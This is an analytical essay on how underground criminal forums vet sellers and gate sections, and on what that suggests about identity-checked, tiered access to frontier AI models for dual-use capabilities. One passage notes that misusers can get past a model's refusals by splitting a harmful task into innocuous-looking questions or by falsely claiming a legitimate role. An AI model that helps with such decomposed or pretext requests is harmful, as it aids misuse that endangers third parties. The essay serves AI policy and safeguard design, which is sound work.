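# What Criminal Forums' Vetting of Sellers Suggests about Identity-Checked Access to Frontier AI Models

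## Trust among criminals and the case for checking AI users

An underground forum is an online discussion site where criminals trade goods, services and knowledge, usually under pseudonyms. Many forums check people before letting them join or sell, which is called vetting. Some also have sections open only to members who have passed a check, been promoted or paid a fee.

AI companies have begun to do something that looks similar. Some would rather not offer everybody all the abilities of their frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, so they use tiered access, which gives users more of a model's abilities once they have shown who they are or what they intend. Criminals have strong reasons to dislike checks and fees, so if they accept them anyway, perhaps the checks work. How far that inference goes depends on what problem each system is meant to solve.

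### Who uses a forum, and why trade there is hard

Buyers come to a criminal forum for stolen card numbers, malicious software, access to a company's network, or a person who can turn a hijacked bank account into cash. Vendors, or sellers, advertise these things, often in their own discussion threads, where customers leave comments. Moderators police the posts, and administrators run the site, pay for its hosting and set its rules. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) compared 23 forums, which ranged from about 7,000 members to more than five million.

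It is somewhat puzzling that criminal forums support any trade at all. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) set out to explain why they do, using interviews in 20 countries with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals. Criminals anywhere cannot sue or call the police when a partner cheats them. Online, they also cannot threaten the partner with violence, because a nickname hides who the partner is. There are weaker punishments, such as publishing a cheat's real name, but someone has to find the name first.

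Criminals get around this on a small scale by dealing repeatedly with the same people. One of Lusthaus's interviewees, a former malware trader from Eastern Europe, reasoned that after a couple of good deals a partner would earn more by continuing to trade than by cheating. Another, from North America, asked trusted contacts for recommendations and treated forums as "a sort of last resort because of the ripper potential". A ripper is a trader who takes payment without delivering.

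None of this helps a newcomer who has no contacts, and it does not work on a site with thousands of members who are mostly strangers. Lusthaus borrows a general rule from the economist Douglass North that cooperation is hard to sustain when people deal with each other only once, when they know little about each other's past conduct, and when there are many of them. A large forum can easily have all three problems at once.

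### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave economists their standard account of markets in which buyers know less than sellers. When Akerlof shared the economics Nobel, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Its main example is the market for used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The owner of a used car knows whether it is any good and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

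Stolen card numbers are an equally good example. Suppose that half of the lists for sale on a forum are worth $100 to a buyer, and the other half are worth nothing because the numbers are dead or invented. Buyers cannot tell which is which, so they offer the average, $50. A vendor with a good list who could make $80 by using the cards or selling to a regular partner will not accept $50, and leaves. The vendors with worthless lists stay. Soon every list on offer is worthless, buyers find this out, and trade stops, even though some buyers would have paid $90 for a good list and some vendors would have accepted it. In this process, called adverse selection, bad sellers drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell them apart before a deal.

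If the good vendors in that example had been willing to take $40 rather than $80, they would have stayed, and the market would have survived with the honest vendors subsidising the frauds. ("Honest" here means only that the vendor delivers what the buyer paid for.) But a market can collapse even without a stark split between perfect and worthless goods. In Akerlof's formal version, quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. At a price *p* between 0 and 2, however, owners offer only the cars whose quality is at or below *p*, and the average quality of those is *p*/2. The average car on offer is therefore worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars among those remaining then drop out as well. At prices above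 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

Akerlof concluded from this that the damage a cheat does includes both the money victims lose and the honest business that never takes place. People can gain by building institutions that recover this lost business. Akerlof expected such private institutions to appear, but warned that they tend to concentrate power in a few hands.

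Criminal goods are in some ways harder for buyers to judge than used cars. Campobasso and colleagues point out that a vendor who has found an unknown flaw in a program cannot explain how it works without revealing the flaw itself. A stolen bank login loses much of its value if the vendor has also sold it to five other people, and the buyer has no way of knowing.

Moral hazard is a separate problem that arises after two parties agree on a deal, when one of them cheats because they face little penalty for it. A vendor with a good list may still take the money, send nothing, and come back the next day under a new nickname.

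### What happened in markets with no gate

In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied Akerlof's model to criminal markets that were open to anyone. These markets were channels on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old public text chat system, rather than modern forums. Joining often took only a username, and channels came and went quickly. Herley and Florêncio, both researchers at Microsoft, examined whether measurements published by others made economic sense, and gathered no new data.

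They thought the figures mostly did not, because sellers were asking between 50 cents and $12 for card numbers that supposedly gave access to thousands of dollars. They attributed the low prices to rippers having swamped the channels, so that a buyer was paying for a small chance of getting something real. There was some direct evidence of this. In one channel that Franklin and colleagues described in a 2007 paper, 22% of posted card numbers failed a simple arithmetic test that valid numbers pass. The same channel had automatic commands for checking whether a card was good, but they did not work as advertised and may have been a way for the channel's administrator to steal the cards. Elsewhere, traders accused of ripping could switch nicknames and start again.

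Herley and Florêncio describe the effect as a tax on every transaction and give an example of how large it could be. In a victim survey, the typical fraud on a stolen card was $350. Suppose banks block 90% of it, so that a working number is worth $35 to a buyer. If numbers sell for $3.50 and buyers want to double their money, each number must bring in $7 on average. The share *q* of numbers that come from rippers is then given by 35 × (1 − *q*) = 7, so *q* is 0.8. Out of 1,000 sales, the rippers collect $2,800 and the real sellers $700.

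The 80% is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the inputs. If banks had blocked 95% of the fraud, the same calculation would give 60%. Nobody could measure the true figure, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio relied on had recorded a completed sale. Still, the direction of the argument seems sound, since quite different kinds of evidence fit it: the low prices, the junk card numbers and the constant complaints about rippers.

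Herley and Florêncio concluded that the underground economy had two tiers. People who had found reliable partners dealt with them privately and escaped the tax. That left the open channels to newcomers, people with goods they could not use themselves, and rippers, so much of the activity consisted of would-be criminals cheating one another. Because there was no barrier to entry, Herley and Florêncio found it hard to imagine anything that would keep the quality of sellers high.

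Vetting matters because a forum with lasting accounts and a check on new sellers has at least some of what the chat channels lacked. Campobasso and colleagues found that forums that verified their sellers were more likely to show signs of real trade.

### Why an AI company might want to know who is asking

AI providers face a different uncertainty, about what users intend to do with dual-use capabilities. These are abilities that serve attack as well as defence or research. The usual example is finding flaws in software. A program's owner wants to find them to repair them and an attacker wants to find them to break in, but both can send a model the same code with the same request.

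Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone designing a vaccine needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A model asked this question must either frustrate the vaccine designer or risk helping the attacker. Attackers can also exploit a model's willingness to answer by breaking a plainly harmful task into a series of questions that don't look alarming individually.

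A model can't rely on the user's own explanation, because a liar can type "I work in a vaccine laboratory" as easily as a vaccine researcher can. A more capable model would have the same problem, since nothing in the conversation establishes who is typing. Wybitul therefore proposes using outside evidence, such as an identity document, a link to an institution or an official certificate. In the scheme's biology example, basic knowledge stays open to all, an identity check unlocks gene-editing protocols, and only a biosafety certificate unlocks an answer to the question about surface proteins. Wybitul presents this as a high-level proposal, so it gives reasons to try such checks but does not test them.

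*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) similarly proposes, for computer security, that a developer could give defenders better access after checking an organisation's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of particular staff. Such programmes now exist, including OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places between public release and access limited to a small, closed group.

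### Where the checks come from

These proposals are modeled on banks' know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and often use the same name. A KYC check means verifying who a customer is, and sometimes what the customer intends, before providing a service. Banks adopted these checks largely because of money laundering, the practice of making criminal proceeds look lawful.

In the United States the history goes back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The act required banks to identify people making transactions, keep records, and report cash transactions above $10,000, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the act. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from many countries, urged banks everywhere to identify all the people they do business with. Its statement, *Prevention of criminal use of the banking system*,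 had no legal force. The committee worried that banks might "unwittingly" serve as go-betweens for criminals, which is close to the position of an AI company answering the question about surface proteins.

By 2001 the idea had come to closely resemble tiered access. The Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) called for a "tiered" system with more thorough checks on riskier accounts, and for banks to keep monitoring accounts for suspicious activity after opening them. That same year, the USA PATRIOT Act strengthened American rules on identifying customers.

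Banks monitor accounts because customers can evade reporting rules. Once banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts to stay under the limit, and Congress later made that a crime. AI users can split a harmful task into innocuous questions in much the same way. An identity check does not prevent customers from splitting transactions, but it lets the bank add them up under a named account.

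Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explicitly follows the example of banks. It suggests that developers could ask for government identification, check lists of known terrorists and review a user's past queries before granting access to dual-use capabilities.

### The question

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the most confident case for such checks. It argues that KYC deters misuse because a bad actor has to get past the identity check, and because a company that catches someone misusing a model can withdraw access and make that person get past the check again. Rippers in open chat channels faced no such obstacle because they could easily take a new nickname.

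The reasoning is plausible, but it needs evidence from people who have run similar checks for years and had something to lose if the checks failed. Administrators of criminal forums have that experience. If they find vetting and restricted sections worth the trouble, does that suggest that identity-checked tiers would keep dangerous AI capabilities from people who would misuse them?

Whether checks keep out the people they are meant to keep out, with a burden everyone else will accept, is a matter of evidence. Their purpose is easier to overlook. A forum vets its vendors so that buyers get what they paid for, and the hidden facts are about the seller. An AI company is itself the seller, and the hidden fact is what the customer wants the model for. Of Akerlof's own examples, health insurance is closer to this than used cars are, because applicants know more about their health than the insurer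 does. But an insurer that accepts the wrong customer bears the loss itself, while much of the harm from an AI company's mistake may fall on people who had no part in the deal.

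## How forums vet members and sellers

Forum buyers want to know whether a vendor has real goods and will deliver them once paid. Administrators share these concerns and also worry that a newcomer may be a police officer. No single check covers all three concerns, so forums tend to combine several.

| Method | What the applicant supplies | Who judges | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
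| Vouching | The word of existing members | The sponsors, then administrators or other members | Rippers, beginners and police |
| Interview | Answers to a member's questions | The interviewer and anyone who reads the transcript | The same, when the applicant has no sponsor |
| Entry fee | Money that the applicant will not get back | Nobody | Idle visitors, and cheats who return under new names |
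| Security deposit | Money that a cheat would lose | Moderators | Cheating after a deal |
| Product sample | A free copy or trial | A trusted member | Bad goods |
| Official review | A free copy, sent to the forum's reviewers | A reviewer whom the group assigns | Bad goods, and praise from the vendor's friends |
| "Verified vendor" label | Goods, a trading record or both | Administrators or moderators | Bad goods and unreliable vendors |

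### Vouching and interviews

A careful criminal can investigate a possible partner without a forum's help. Lusthaus found that, besides asking trusted contacts, some compare a person's claims with old posts or break into the person's email. This takes time, and each trader has to repeat it for each new partner. When a forum admits members by vouching, a few people vet each newcomer once on behalf of all the members.

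The applicant first has to find sponsors, existing members who will vouch for them. Elite forums commonly require at least two, and some require more or accept only sponsors who have been members for a certain number of years. If the applicant is admitted and later breaks the rules, the sponsors may lose their membership or have to repay the victims.

This liability gives a sponsor a reason to be careful. Suppose a ripper offers a member $200 for a recommendation and then steals $2,000. Without liability, the member keeps the $200 at no risk, but a member who must repay the $2,000 if the theft is discovered will profit on average only if the chance of discovery is below 10%.

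The drawback of vouching is that it admits a mediocre programmer with two friends on the forum but excludes a skilled one who knows nobody there. Darkode, an English-language forum for technically skilled criminals that ran from 2008 until police shut it down in 2015, offered interviews to people without a sponsor. An administrator set out what kinds of question to ask, and the interviewer had to publish the conversation in the applicant's introduction thread, where other members could catch false claims or notice that the interviewer had been too lenient.

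### How Darkode admitted people

Most newcomers to the forum Darkode came by invitation. Each member had two invitations, and a newcomer needed only one sponsor. Newcomers wrote an introduction, existing members discussed it, and anyone rejected lost their account. Those accepted started at the lowest membership level.

Researchers later read these introductions in a leaked copy of the forum's database. Dupont, Côté and colleagues (2017), in *Darkode*, examined 344 applications, some from members returning after a long absence. They recorded who had sponsored each applicant, which other forums the applicant belonged to, and what the applicant said about skills, business interests, products for sale and reasons for joining.

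Lusthaus reports that more than 90% of the applications named a sponsor. Four administrators issued 38% of the invitations, while some senior members invited hardly anyone and concentrated on their own business. Where the outcome is known, about 95% of applications succeeded. Only 7% of the comments on applications expressed distrust.

Dupont and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that 95% of applicants succeeded. Lusthaus suggests that the main selection happened before people applied, because applicants needed an invitation and many invitations came from the most trusted people on the site. Suppose 1,000 people want to join, and 100 of them can persuade a member to give them one of the member's two invitations. If the forum accepts 95 of those, the success rate is 95% among applicants but 9.5% among everyone who wanted to join.

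This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it, because people who got neither an invitation nor an interview left no introduction to count. Administrators also issued a large share of the invitations, and ordinary members may have hesitated to object to someone an administrator had brought in. If so, the low rate of distrustful comments partly reflects deference.

Members rejected some applicants, and Holt and Dupont (2019), in *Exploring the factors associated with rejection from a closed cybercrime community*, looked for what those applicants had in common. Their involvement with hackers and the criminal market seemed to make them too risky. Holt and Dupont suggest that members may have been protecting the group's security and operations, which is a different aim from making sure buyers get their goods.

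Administrators could also waive the forum's rules. A well-known criminal called J.P. Morgan, whom Lusthaus links to ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), joined without meeting some of the published requirements. Some members objected because they thought the rules were basic to how the forum worked. J.P. Morgan had already proved competent and reliable elsewhere, so the exception makes much more sense if the rules were meant to test strangers for those qualities than if they were meant to establish who was behind the name.

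Despite this screening, Dupont and colleagues concluded that trust on Darkode "remained elusive", with a lot of suspicion and many accusations between traders. The admission process could establish that someone was a real criminal with useful skills, but not whether they would cheat other members when given the chance.

### Entry fees

It costs nothing to claim to be honest, so the claim doesn't help a forum tell honest applicants from cheats. A costly signal is an action that is worth its price only to an honest trader. An entry fee is the simplest example. If a vendor makes $50 on each sale, a $200 fee pays for itself after four sales. A cheat who steals $150 before moderators ban the account loses $50 overall and must pay another $200 to come back.

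Registration fees have usually been modest. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (Haslebacher, Onaolapo and Stringhini, 2016) surveyed 25 forums trading stolen card data in 2015 and found that only three charged for registration, at $50 or $100. For *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), Jeannot, Marion and colleagues paid $200 to register on exploit.in, a large Russian-language forum.

*Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) describes a Russian-English forum that admits newcomers only by invitation or for a substantial payment. Mischinger and colleagues expect the two routes to select different people. Somebody with an invitation already has contacts among hackers and is probably more skilled, while somebody who has paid has shown commitment and has a strong incentive to commit crimes to earn the money back. In both cases a ban should matter more, because getting back in is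 difficult. Mischinger and colleagues inferred these expectations from incentives and did not test them.

A forum learns very little about a person's purpose by charging a fee. Lusthaus thinks that even $100 may keep out inexperienced youngsters, and that some private security firms may have rules against giving money to criminals. But undercover police and university researchers could pay, as Jeannot and colleagues did to read the restricted parts of exploit.in.

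### Deposits and the arithmetic of honesty

A fee is gone whether the vendor behaves well or badly afterwards. A security deposit is different because the vendor loses it by cheating, so it can affect behaviour after a deal is agreed. It works together with the vendor's prospects. A vendor who expects to earn a lot under a particular nickname has a reason not to ruin that name. In simple terms, a seller stays honest when

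gain from cheating < deposit + value of future trade.

The gain is how much more the seller makes by cheating than an honest deal would have brought. The value of future trade is the profit the seller would lose if they lost the nickname.

Jeannot and colleagues studied 491 threads about crypters, tools that disguise malicious software so that antivirus programs miss it. When a vendor's thread broke the forum's trading rules or drew a warning, moderators closed it and demanded a deposit before the vendor could reopen it. Jeannot and colleagues put these deposits at $500 to $1,500 in one part of their paper and $1,000 to $1,800 in another. The example below uses the first range and assumes that a vendor caught cheating loses the whole deposit.

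One vendor in the study charged $600 a month for a crypter. If a vendor with no plans to stay took one such payment and delivered nothing, they would gain $600, ignoring the cost of providing the service. They would still be $100 ahead after losing a $500 deposit, but losing a $1,500 deposit would leave them $900 behind.

But the vendor might take money from three customers before the first one complains. The gain is then $1,800, which exceeds even the $1,500 deposit. If the vendor also expects $4,000 in future profits, cheating puts $5,500 at risk, and honesty is clearly the better choice. A $500 deposit would also have been enough in that case, since the vendor would still have $4,500 at risk.

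So a deposit matters most for new vendors and small deals. Another service in the study cost $3,000 a month, twice the $1,500 deposit, so a vendor with nothing else to lose would profit by stealing a single payment and forfeiting the deposit. For expensive goods, buyers have to rely on the vendor's wish to keep trading, or on escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive.

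The inequality also assumes that cheats always face the consequences, but they may not. The former malware trader from Eastern Europe who explained to Lusthaus why regular partners stay honest also described hiring an unfamiliar programmer through a forum. The programmer asked for 30% of the price in advance, and the trader paid all of it. If the programmer had disappeared, a public complaint would have ruined the programmer's reputation, but the trader would probably not have posted one because it would not have brought the money back.

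If victims complain only some of the time, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion. With $5,500 at stake, as in the example, stealing $1,800 becomes worthwhile once the chance of punishment falls below about a third. Future trade also stops mattering to a vendor who is about to retire, so a long honest record is good evidence about a vendor who plans to continue but rather weak evidence about one who is leaving.

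A deposit can also be too small to deter cheating. On Altenen, the largest of the card forums that Haslebacher and colleagues studied closely, vendors could pay $50 into a fund that refunded buyers when goods did not arrive. Card numbers there and on similar forums sold for about $10 on average, so the deposit equaled the price of about five cards. The fund could compensate a victim, but $50 would hardly have deterred a bulk seller from cheating.

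It is hard to say whether the larger deposits on exploit.in worked. Experienced members there estimated that most crypter vendors were either scammers or not good enough. Jeannot and colleagues could not check this opinion against completed sales, but it suggests that buyers were far from considering the problem solved.

### How newcomers gain trust

New vendors have no track record, so buyers avoid them. Researchers call this the cold start problem. It hurts honest newcomers, but it also helps keep established vendors honest. If a new nickname could attract customers at once, a vendor could cheat buyers and switch nicknames without losing future trade. In an experiment on eBay, a legal marketplace, buyers paid about 8% more for identical goods when an experienced seller used an established account rather than a new one.

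New vendors on exploit.in try to make up for their lack of reputation with generous terms. Jeannot and colleagues found vendors offering discounts to their first 50 customers, posting antivirus scans of files they had disguised, and promising free replacements if an antivirus program caught a file within three to seven days. One vendor offered three free jobs to the first customer with a reputation score of at least 15. Free work helped the vendor more if it went to somebody whose opinion other buyers would respect.

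Hack Forums, an English-language forum with more than five million members, has unusually detailed records of how newcomers trade. Its administrators introduced contracts in June 2018 and made them compulsory in March 2019. The contracts have no legal force but record what each side has promised. The details stay private unless the person who starts the contract, usually the buyer, publishes them. Publishing them is a risky signal, because they may be evidence of a crime.

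Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues, in *Breaking the Ice*, analysed about 344,000 of these contracts, made up to November 2022. Only about 5% were public, and traders used them mostly early in their careers, often just once. Buyers were also more likely to make a contract public when the seller was inexperienced. Established sellers disliked public contracts. Of the public contracts buyers proposed to them, 27.7% ended in cancellation, refusal or expiry, compared with 11.5% of private ones.

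Traders completed 49.5% of public contracts and 40.2% of private ones, but this is limited evidence that openness helps a deal succeed. The forum had hidden whether about a third of the contracts were originally public, so Marjanov and colleagues estimated this with a statistical model. Uncompleted contracts also include offers that the other side turned down, so not all of them were frauds. Fewer than 1% of contracts ended in a dispute.

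More importantly, the difference disappeared when Marjanov and colleagues took account of how experienced the traders were, using only contracts from before the gap in the records. Making a contract public therefore seems to have had little effect of its own on whether the parties completed it. The study does show fairly well that new traders have to give up some secrecy, and that they stop doing so once they have a record to point to. The share of public contracts fell from over 20% in the market's first months to about 5%, although some of that fall probably happened because the compulsory rule brought in traders who disliked the system.

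Much of this trade was not very serious crime. In a sample of 2,500 public contracts, 30% were for exchanging cryptocurrencies and 12% were for openly malicious tools or services. Sellers of more dangerous goods may be less willing to publish anything.

### Samples and official reviewers

Buyers may want evidence about the product as well as the vendor's trading record. Many forums use free samples for this, which members call vouch copies. A vendor gives one to a trusted member, who tests it and writes a detailed review under the advertisement. Li and Liao, in *Understanding and Analyzing Appraisal Systems in the Underground Marketplaces*, identified 56,229 such reviews by 18,701 reviewers, posted on eight marketplaces between 2006 and 2023.

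Some forums have official groups of reviewers. To join one on Hack Forums, applicants had to have been members long enough, have enough posts and no reports of scamming, and write a trial review. Vendors sent samples to the group, which assigned a reviewer at random. This kept vendors from picking a friend. The reviewer used a template to rate qualities such as originality and ease of use.

Vendors chose most reviewers directly, from outside any official group. Li and Liao found 782 advertisements that stated requirements for reviewers. About two thirds required a paid VIP membership, which cost $25 for six months on Hack Forums, and 29% required a minimum number of posts. These requirements are easy to check and show that a person has put time or money into the forum, but not that the person can test malicious software.

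The reviews seem to contain real information. One vendor advertised a crypter as fully undetectable, but the reviewer reported that an antivirus program had marked the file as suspicious. Li and Liao searched for the kind of concrete details that investigators use, such as file fingerprints, and found them in 50.2% of these reviews but only 2.7% of ordinary ones. This measures how informative the reviews were, not how accurate. Malicious software was also a small part of the total. The general malware category made up 4.3% of reviews, while more than a third were about website services such as search engine manipulation.

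Vendors and reviewers can rig reviews. One reviewer on Hack Forums praised tablet computers that had never arrived, and the vendor was a friend. Another vendor wrote reviews under a second account, which an administrator exposed by comparing IP addresses. Leaked private messages from the Nulled forum show a vendor sending a reviewer the text of a favourable review. In another exchange, a reviewer who had left a bad rating without trying the product offered to reconsider in return for a free copy.

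Li and Liao found that only 22 reviewers had drawn complaints about suspicious reviews. This is probably an undercount, because people don't report fake reviews they believe. Even an honest review covers only the copy the reviewer received. A vendor can send a good sample and then sell something worse, so samples help more with adverse selection than with moral hazard.

### What a "verified vendor" has proved

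On some forums, administrators or moderators examine a vendor and the goods, then mark the account "verified vendor" or "reviewed vendor" so that each buyer does not have to repeat the checks. Darkode's administrators first hoped that customer reviews would make formal verification unnecessary. They later introduced a procedure and accepted evidence of a good reputation on other forums. Ghostmarket, another criminal forum, gave the label "trusted member" to users who could prove their "criminal credentials" to the staff.

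To get verified on a forum, an applicant shows stolen data, working software, past deals or the right acquaintances, but seldom the legal name a bank would require. Darkode applicants told the forum about their skills, products and sponsors, according to Dupont and colleagues. The locations on members' profiles were rarely accurate. Members have good reason to withhold their real names, since an enemy could publish them and the police could use a file of them to identify members.

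Forums have a lot of experience in judging whether the person behind a pseudonym is competent and dependable, but very little in establishing who that person is. An AI company that asks for a passport starts by establishing identity, and it may learn a customer's name without learning much about their intentions.

A patient outsider can get past a forum that judges members only by their conduct. In the 2000s, the FBI agent Keith Mularski joined DarkMarket, then perhaps the leading English-language criminal marketplace, under the nickname Master Splyntr. He behaved convincingly enough to become an administrator, and a number of arrests followed.

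## Restricted sections and levels of membership

Any check on newcomers will sometimes let in the wrong person, so many forums also limit what members can see. An administrator can admit only people who have passed a check, or let almost anybody register and restrict only the most valuable sections.

Campobasso and colleagues describe two forums that differ in little except how much of the site they restrict. Both date from 2005 and deal in malicious software, access to company networks and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Forum 9, as the study calls it, had about 82,000 members in 2023 and required manual approval or a fee to register. Forum 3 had about 53,000 members and used the same checks for only one part of the site. A vendor called Grandhost, whom American prosecutors later charged, advertised hosting for criminal websites on both forums from 2010. This pair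 suggests that real trade can survive under either design, though two forums can't show which works better.

Closing the whole site hides it from casual observers, but vendors lose customers. If administrators close only one section, vendors keep those customers and administrators can watch newcomers for a while before promoting them, though anyone, including the police, can still read the open part.

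Some forums charge for registration and also restrict what new members can see. Exploit, the Russian-language forum that charged researchers $200 to register, shows new members only part of its content until they have built up trust, according to *Infrastructure of trust*, a report by Kulishenko and Belei for the security company Positive Technologies.

### Darkode's ladder

Darkode was closed to strangers and divided its members into levels. New members were called "Fresh Fish", and above them were Level 1, Level 2, the moderators and the administrators. Mafi, an administrator, explained that the levels were meant "to be less strict on the invitation", so that more people could contribute and eventually reach Level 1. Lusthaus quotes this from the forum's archive.

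A forum that limits what new members can see can admit strangers it is less sure about. As a made-up example, suppose a good recruit is worth $1,000 to a forum, and an impostor who can see everything does $19,000 of damage. Admitting a stranger is then worthwhile only if the chance that they are an impostor is below 5%. If new members see so little that an impostor can do only $1,000 of damage, the forum can accept a chance of up to 50%. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to limited access for new customers, provided the lower tier withholds whatever could cause the most damage.

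Darkode members restricted to the lower level probably didn't miss very much. Dupont and colleagues noticed that senior sellers liked to trade in the entry-level market, even though they had access to more exclusive sections. Lusthaus thinks they wanted more customers. The administrators had built the upper sections to make trade safer, but a seller who already had a good reputation gained little from the added safety and lost most potential buyers by selling there.

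There is some evidence that higher-level members were more reliable. In an analysis with Dupont, Lusthaus classified 160 complaints from the forum's "Scammers" section. Guests were the accused in 52% of them, Level 1 members in 4.4% and Level 2 members in 1.8%. But the status of the accused was unknown in nearly a third of cases, and junior members may not have dared to accuse senior ones. The percentages are also a poor measure of how likely members of each level were to cheat, because they don't account for how many deals each level made.

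### What is behind the gate

Forum administrators may want to protect valuable goods, exclude cheats or avoid the police, and each aim calls for a different kind of access restriction.

A subscription fee is a reasonable way to keep stolen data scarce. If ten subscribers share 1,000 working logins, each gets 100 on average, but if 1,000 people share them, each gets one. Checking members' trading records is a better way to exclude cheats, though a good record is only weak evidence that someone doesn't work for the police.

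The prices suggest that many paid sections exist to earn money and keep data scarce. Kulishenko and Belei report that a subscription usually costs $10 to $50 a month and covers content such as private leaks and exclusive data. Premium accounts with bulk downloads can cost up to $2,000 a year. One site, DarkForums, sells ranks called VIP, MVP and GOD, which include private chat channels and feeds of leaked data. Campobasso and colleagues often paid only about $10 for a month's access to private sections. A member of Forum 8 told them that its "activation fee" did not open any extra section.

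There is little evidence that the most dangerous goods are in the most restricted sections. Kulishenko and Belei say that much of the "high-value content" lies behind several successive gates and that newcomers never see sensitive discussions, but they give few figures. A high price also doesn't necessarily mean a high potential for harm; a list of bank logins, for example, may be expensive because it is fresh.

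Campobasso and colleagues describe an unusually dangerous offer to which all the reported objections were about fraud, and none about what a buyer might do with the product. In July 2022 a user of Forum 3 advertised what was supposedly the stolen source code of government spyware that could infect Android phones and iPhones after a single click, at an eight-digit price in dollars. Several members replied that a deal of this size needed a large deposit, and one suggested $500,000 or $1 million. The same member thought that even the most honest escrow provider would be tempted by $50 million. Forum 9 banned the seller after an argument with a potential buyer over how to handle the payment.

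Restricted sections probably hold more exclusive and expensive goods, but there is little sign that forums sort goods by how much harm they could do. Tiered access to AI is supposed to sort capabilities by potential harm, so forums offer little precedent for this important part of it.

### The 2021 ban on ransomware advertising

Forums do sometimes act on harm when it threatens the forum itself. The best-known case involves ransomware. By 2021, many ransomware groups rented their software to affiliates, who broke into companies and shared the ransom with the group. The Record's *Popular hacking forum bans ransomware ads* (2021) describes the Russian-language forum XSS as one of the two major places where groups recruited affiliates. REvil, DarkSide and Babuk had all found affiliates there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercrime Forum Bans Ransomware Activity*.

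In May 2021 DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and disrupted supplies on the East Coast. Within days the administrator of XSS banned ransomware affiliate programmes and the rental and sale of ransomware. In the announcement, which *Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* reproduces in translation, the administrator said that the forum would remove all such topics and that "only a few" had turned up. Exploit soon introduced a similar ban. RaidForums also appeared to introduce one, but its administrator was joking.

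The XSS administrator explained, "There's too much publicity" (Krebs on Security, 2021). In a notice published in translation in *A second Russian-language hacking forum bans ransomware-related ads* (Dissent, 2021), Exploit complained that ransomware attracted "a lot of attention" and called the activity unpleasant, apparently because the gangs attacked targets indiscriminately. ReliaQuest, a security company, concluded that the administrators feared more police scrutiny. The timing fits this, since both forums had tolerated ransomware until it interrupted the fuel supply of a large part of the United States.

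Moving the advertisements to a restricted section would have hidden them from outsiders, but it would not have helped much. Everyone would still have noticed the next attack, and investigators would still have asked where the gang had found its affiliates. Restricting access helps when the danger to a forum comes from who can see its content. If the danger comes from what customers do after a sale, administrators have to control how the product is used or ban the product.

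At about the same time, REvil announced that its affiliates could no longer attack healthcare, education or government organisations, and would need approval before infecting any victim. This is much closer to checking a customer's purpose than forums' vetting of sellers is. But REvil was a criminal group under pressure, so its announcement shows what it thought it should say in public, not necessarily what its affiliates did.

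### Where the ransomware trade went

Both forums deleted the old threads in which ransomware groups had advertised. According to ReliaQuest's *How has forum life adapted to the recent ransomware ban*, they "sort of" enforced the ban after that. Infosecurity Magazine reported that analysts at the security company Digital Shadows thought ransomware groups had most likely stayed on the forums, using other names and coded language.

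The ban was also narrow. Exploit said in its notice that it still welcomed coders and "pentesters", who legitimately test networks by breaking into them. A ransomware affiliate needs the same skills. A moderator can fairly easily delete an advertisement that contains the word "ransomware", but it is much harder to tell why somebody wants to hire a person who can get into a company's network.

Some recruiting left the forums. According to Heimdal Security, REvil said it would move from XSS to Exploit, but Exploit then introduced its own ban. Bisson (2021), writing for IBM, linked a new recruitment tactic used by the groups LockBit and Himalaya to the forums becoming less friendly.

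RAMP, a new forum, opened in July 2021 and became a hub for recruiting ransomware affiliates and selling network access, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Seizes RAMP Cybercrime Forum, a Major Hub for Ransomware Activity*. Its founder was later identified as Mikhail Matveev, a Russian linked to several ransomware operations. Comparitech's *Inside RAMP* describes a section dedicated to ransomware partnerships. The FBI seized the forum on 28 January 2026.

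Criminologists call this kind of move displacement, meaning that offenders switch to another supplier, tool or method when one is closed to them. In moving, ransomware groups lost a place where thousands of suitable people already spent their time. CloudSEK's *The Rise and Fall of RAMP* recounts that RAMP had a niche to itself but too few users to sustain a lively forum, so its administrator, Stallman, needed to advertise on other criminal sites.

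After the FBI seized RAMP, T1erOne, a closed forum with paid entry, appeared and openly allowed ransomware. Rapid7, another security company, contrasts it with XSS and Exploit, which still banned ransomware in 2026. Those two forums have therefore kept their bans for almost five years, while ransomware groups have found other places to recruit. This doesn't show whether the bans reduced attacks, since they may have slowed some groups down without stopping them.

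### Impostors on Darkode and DarkMarket

Forums work hard to keep out police and researchers. Kulishenko and Belei describe members who watch for newcomers who use the wrong slang or seem too polite or impatient, and moderators who ban people for asking about others' identities. Some forums check applicants against leaked data for links to law enforcement.

Darkode began as a very small, invitation-only group. As it grew, people suspected that undercover police and employees of security companies had got in. The administrators Mafi and Fubar responded by banning accounts that they thought might not belong to real criminals. A later administrator, Sp3cial1st, took personal control of invitations. Despite these measures, somebody leaked the forum's database of 4,788 discussion threads, which researchers later studied, and the FBI dismantled the forum in July 2015.

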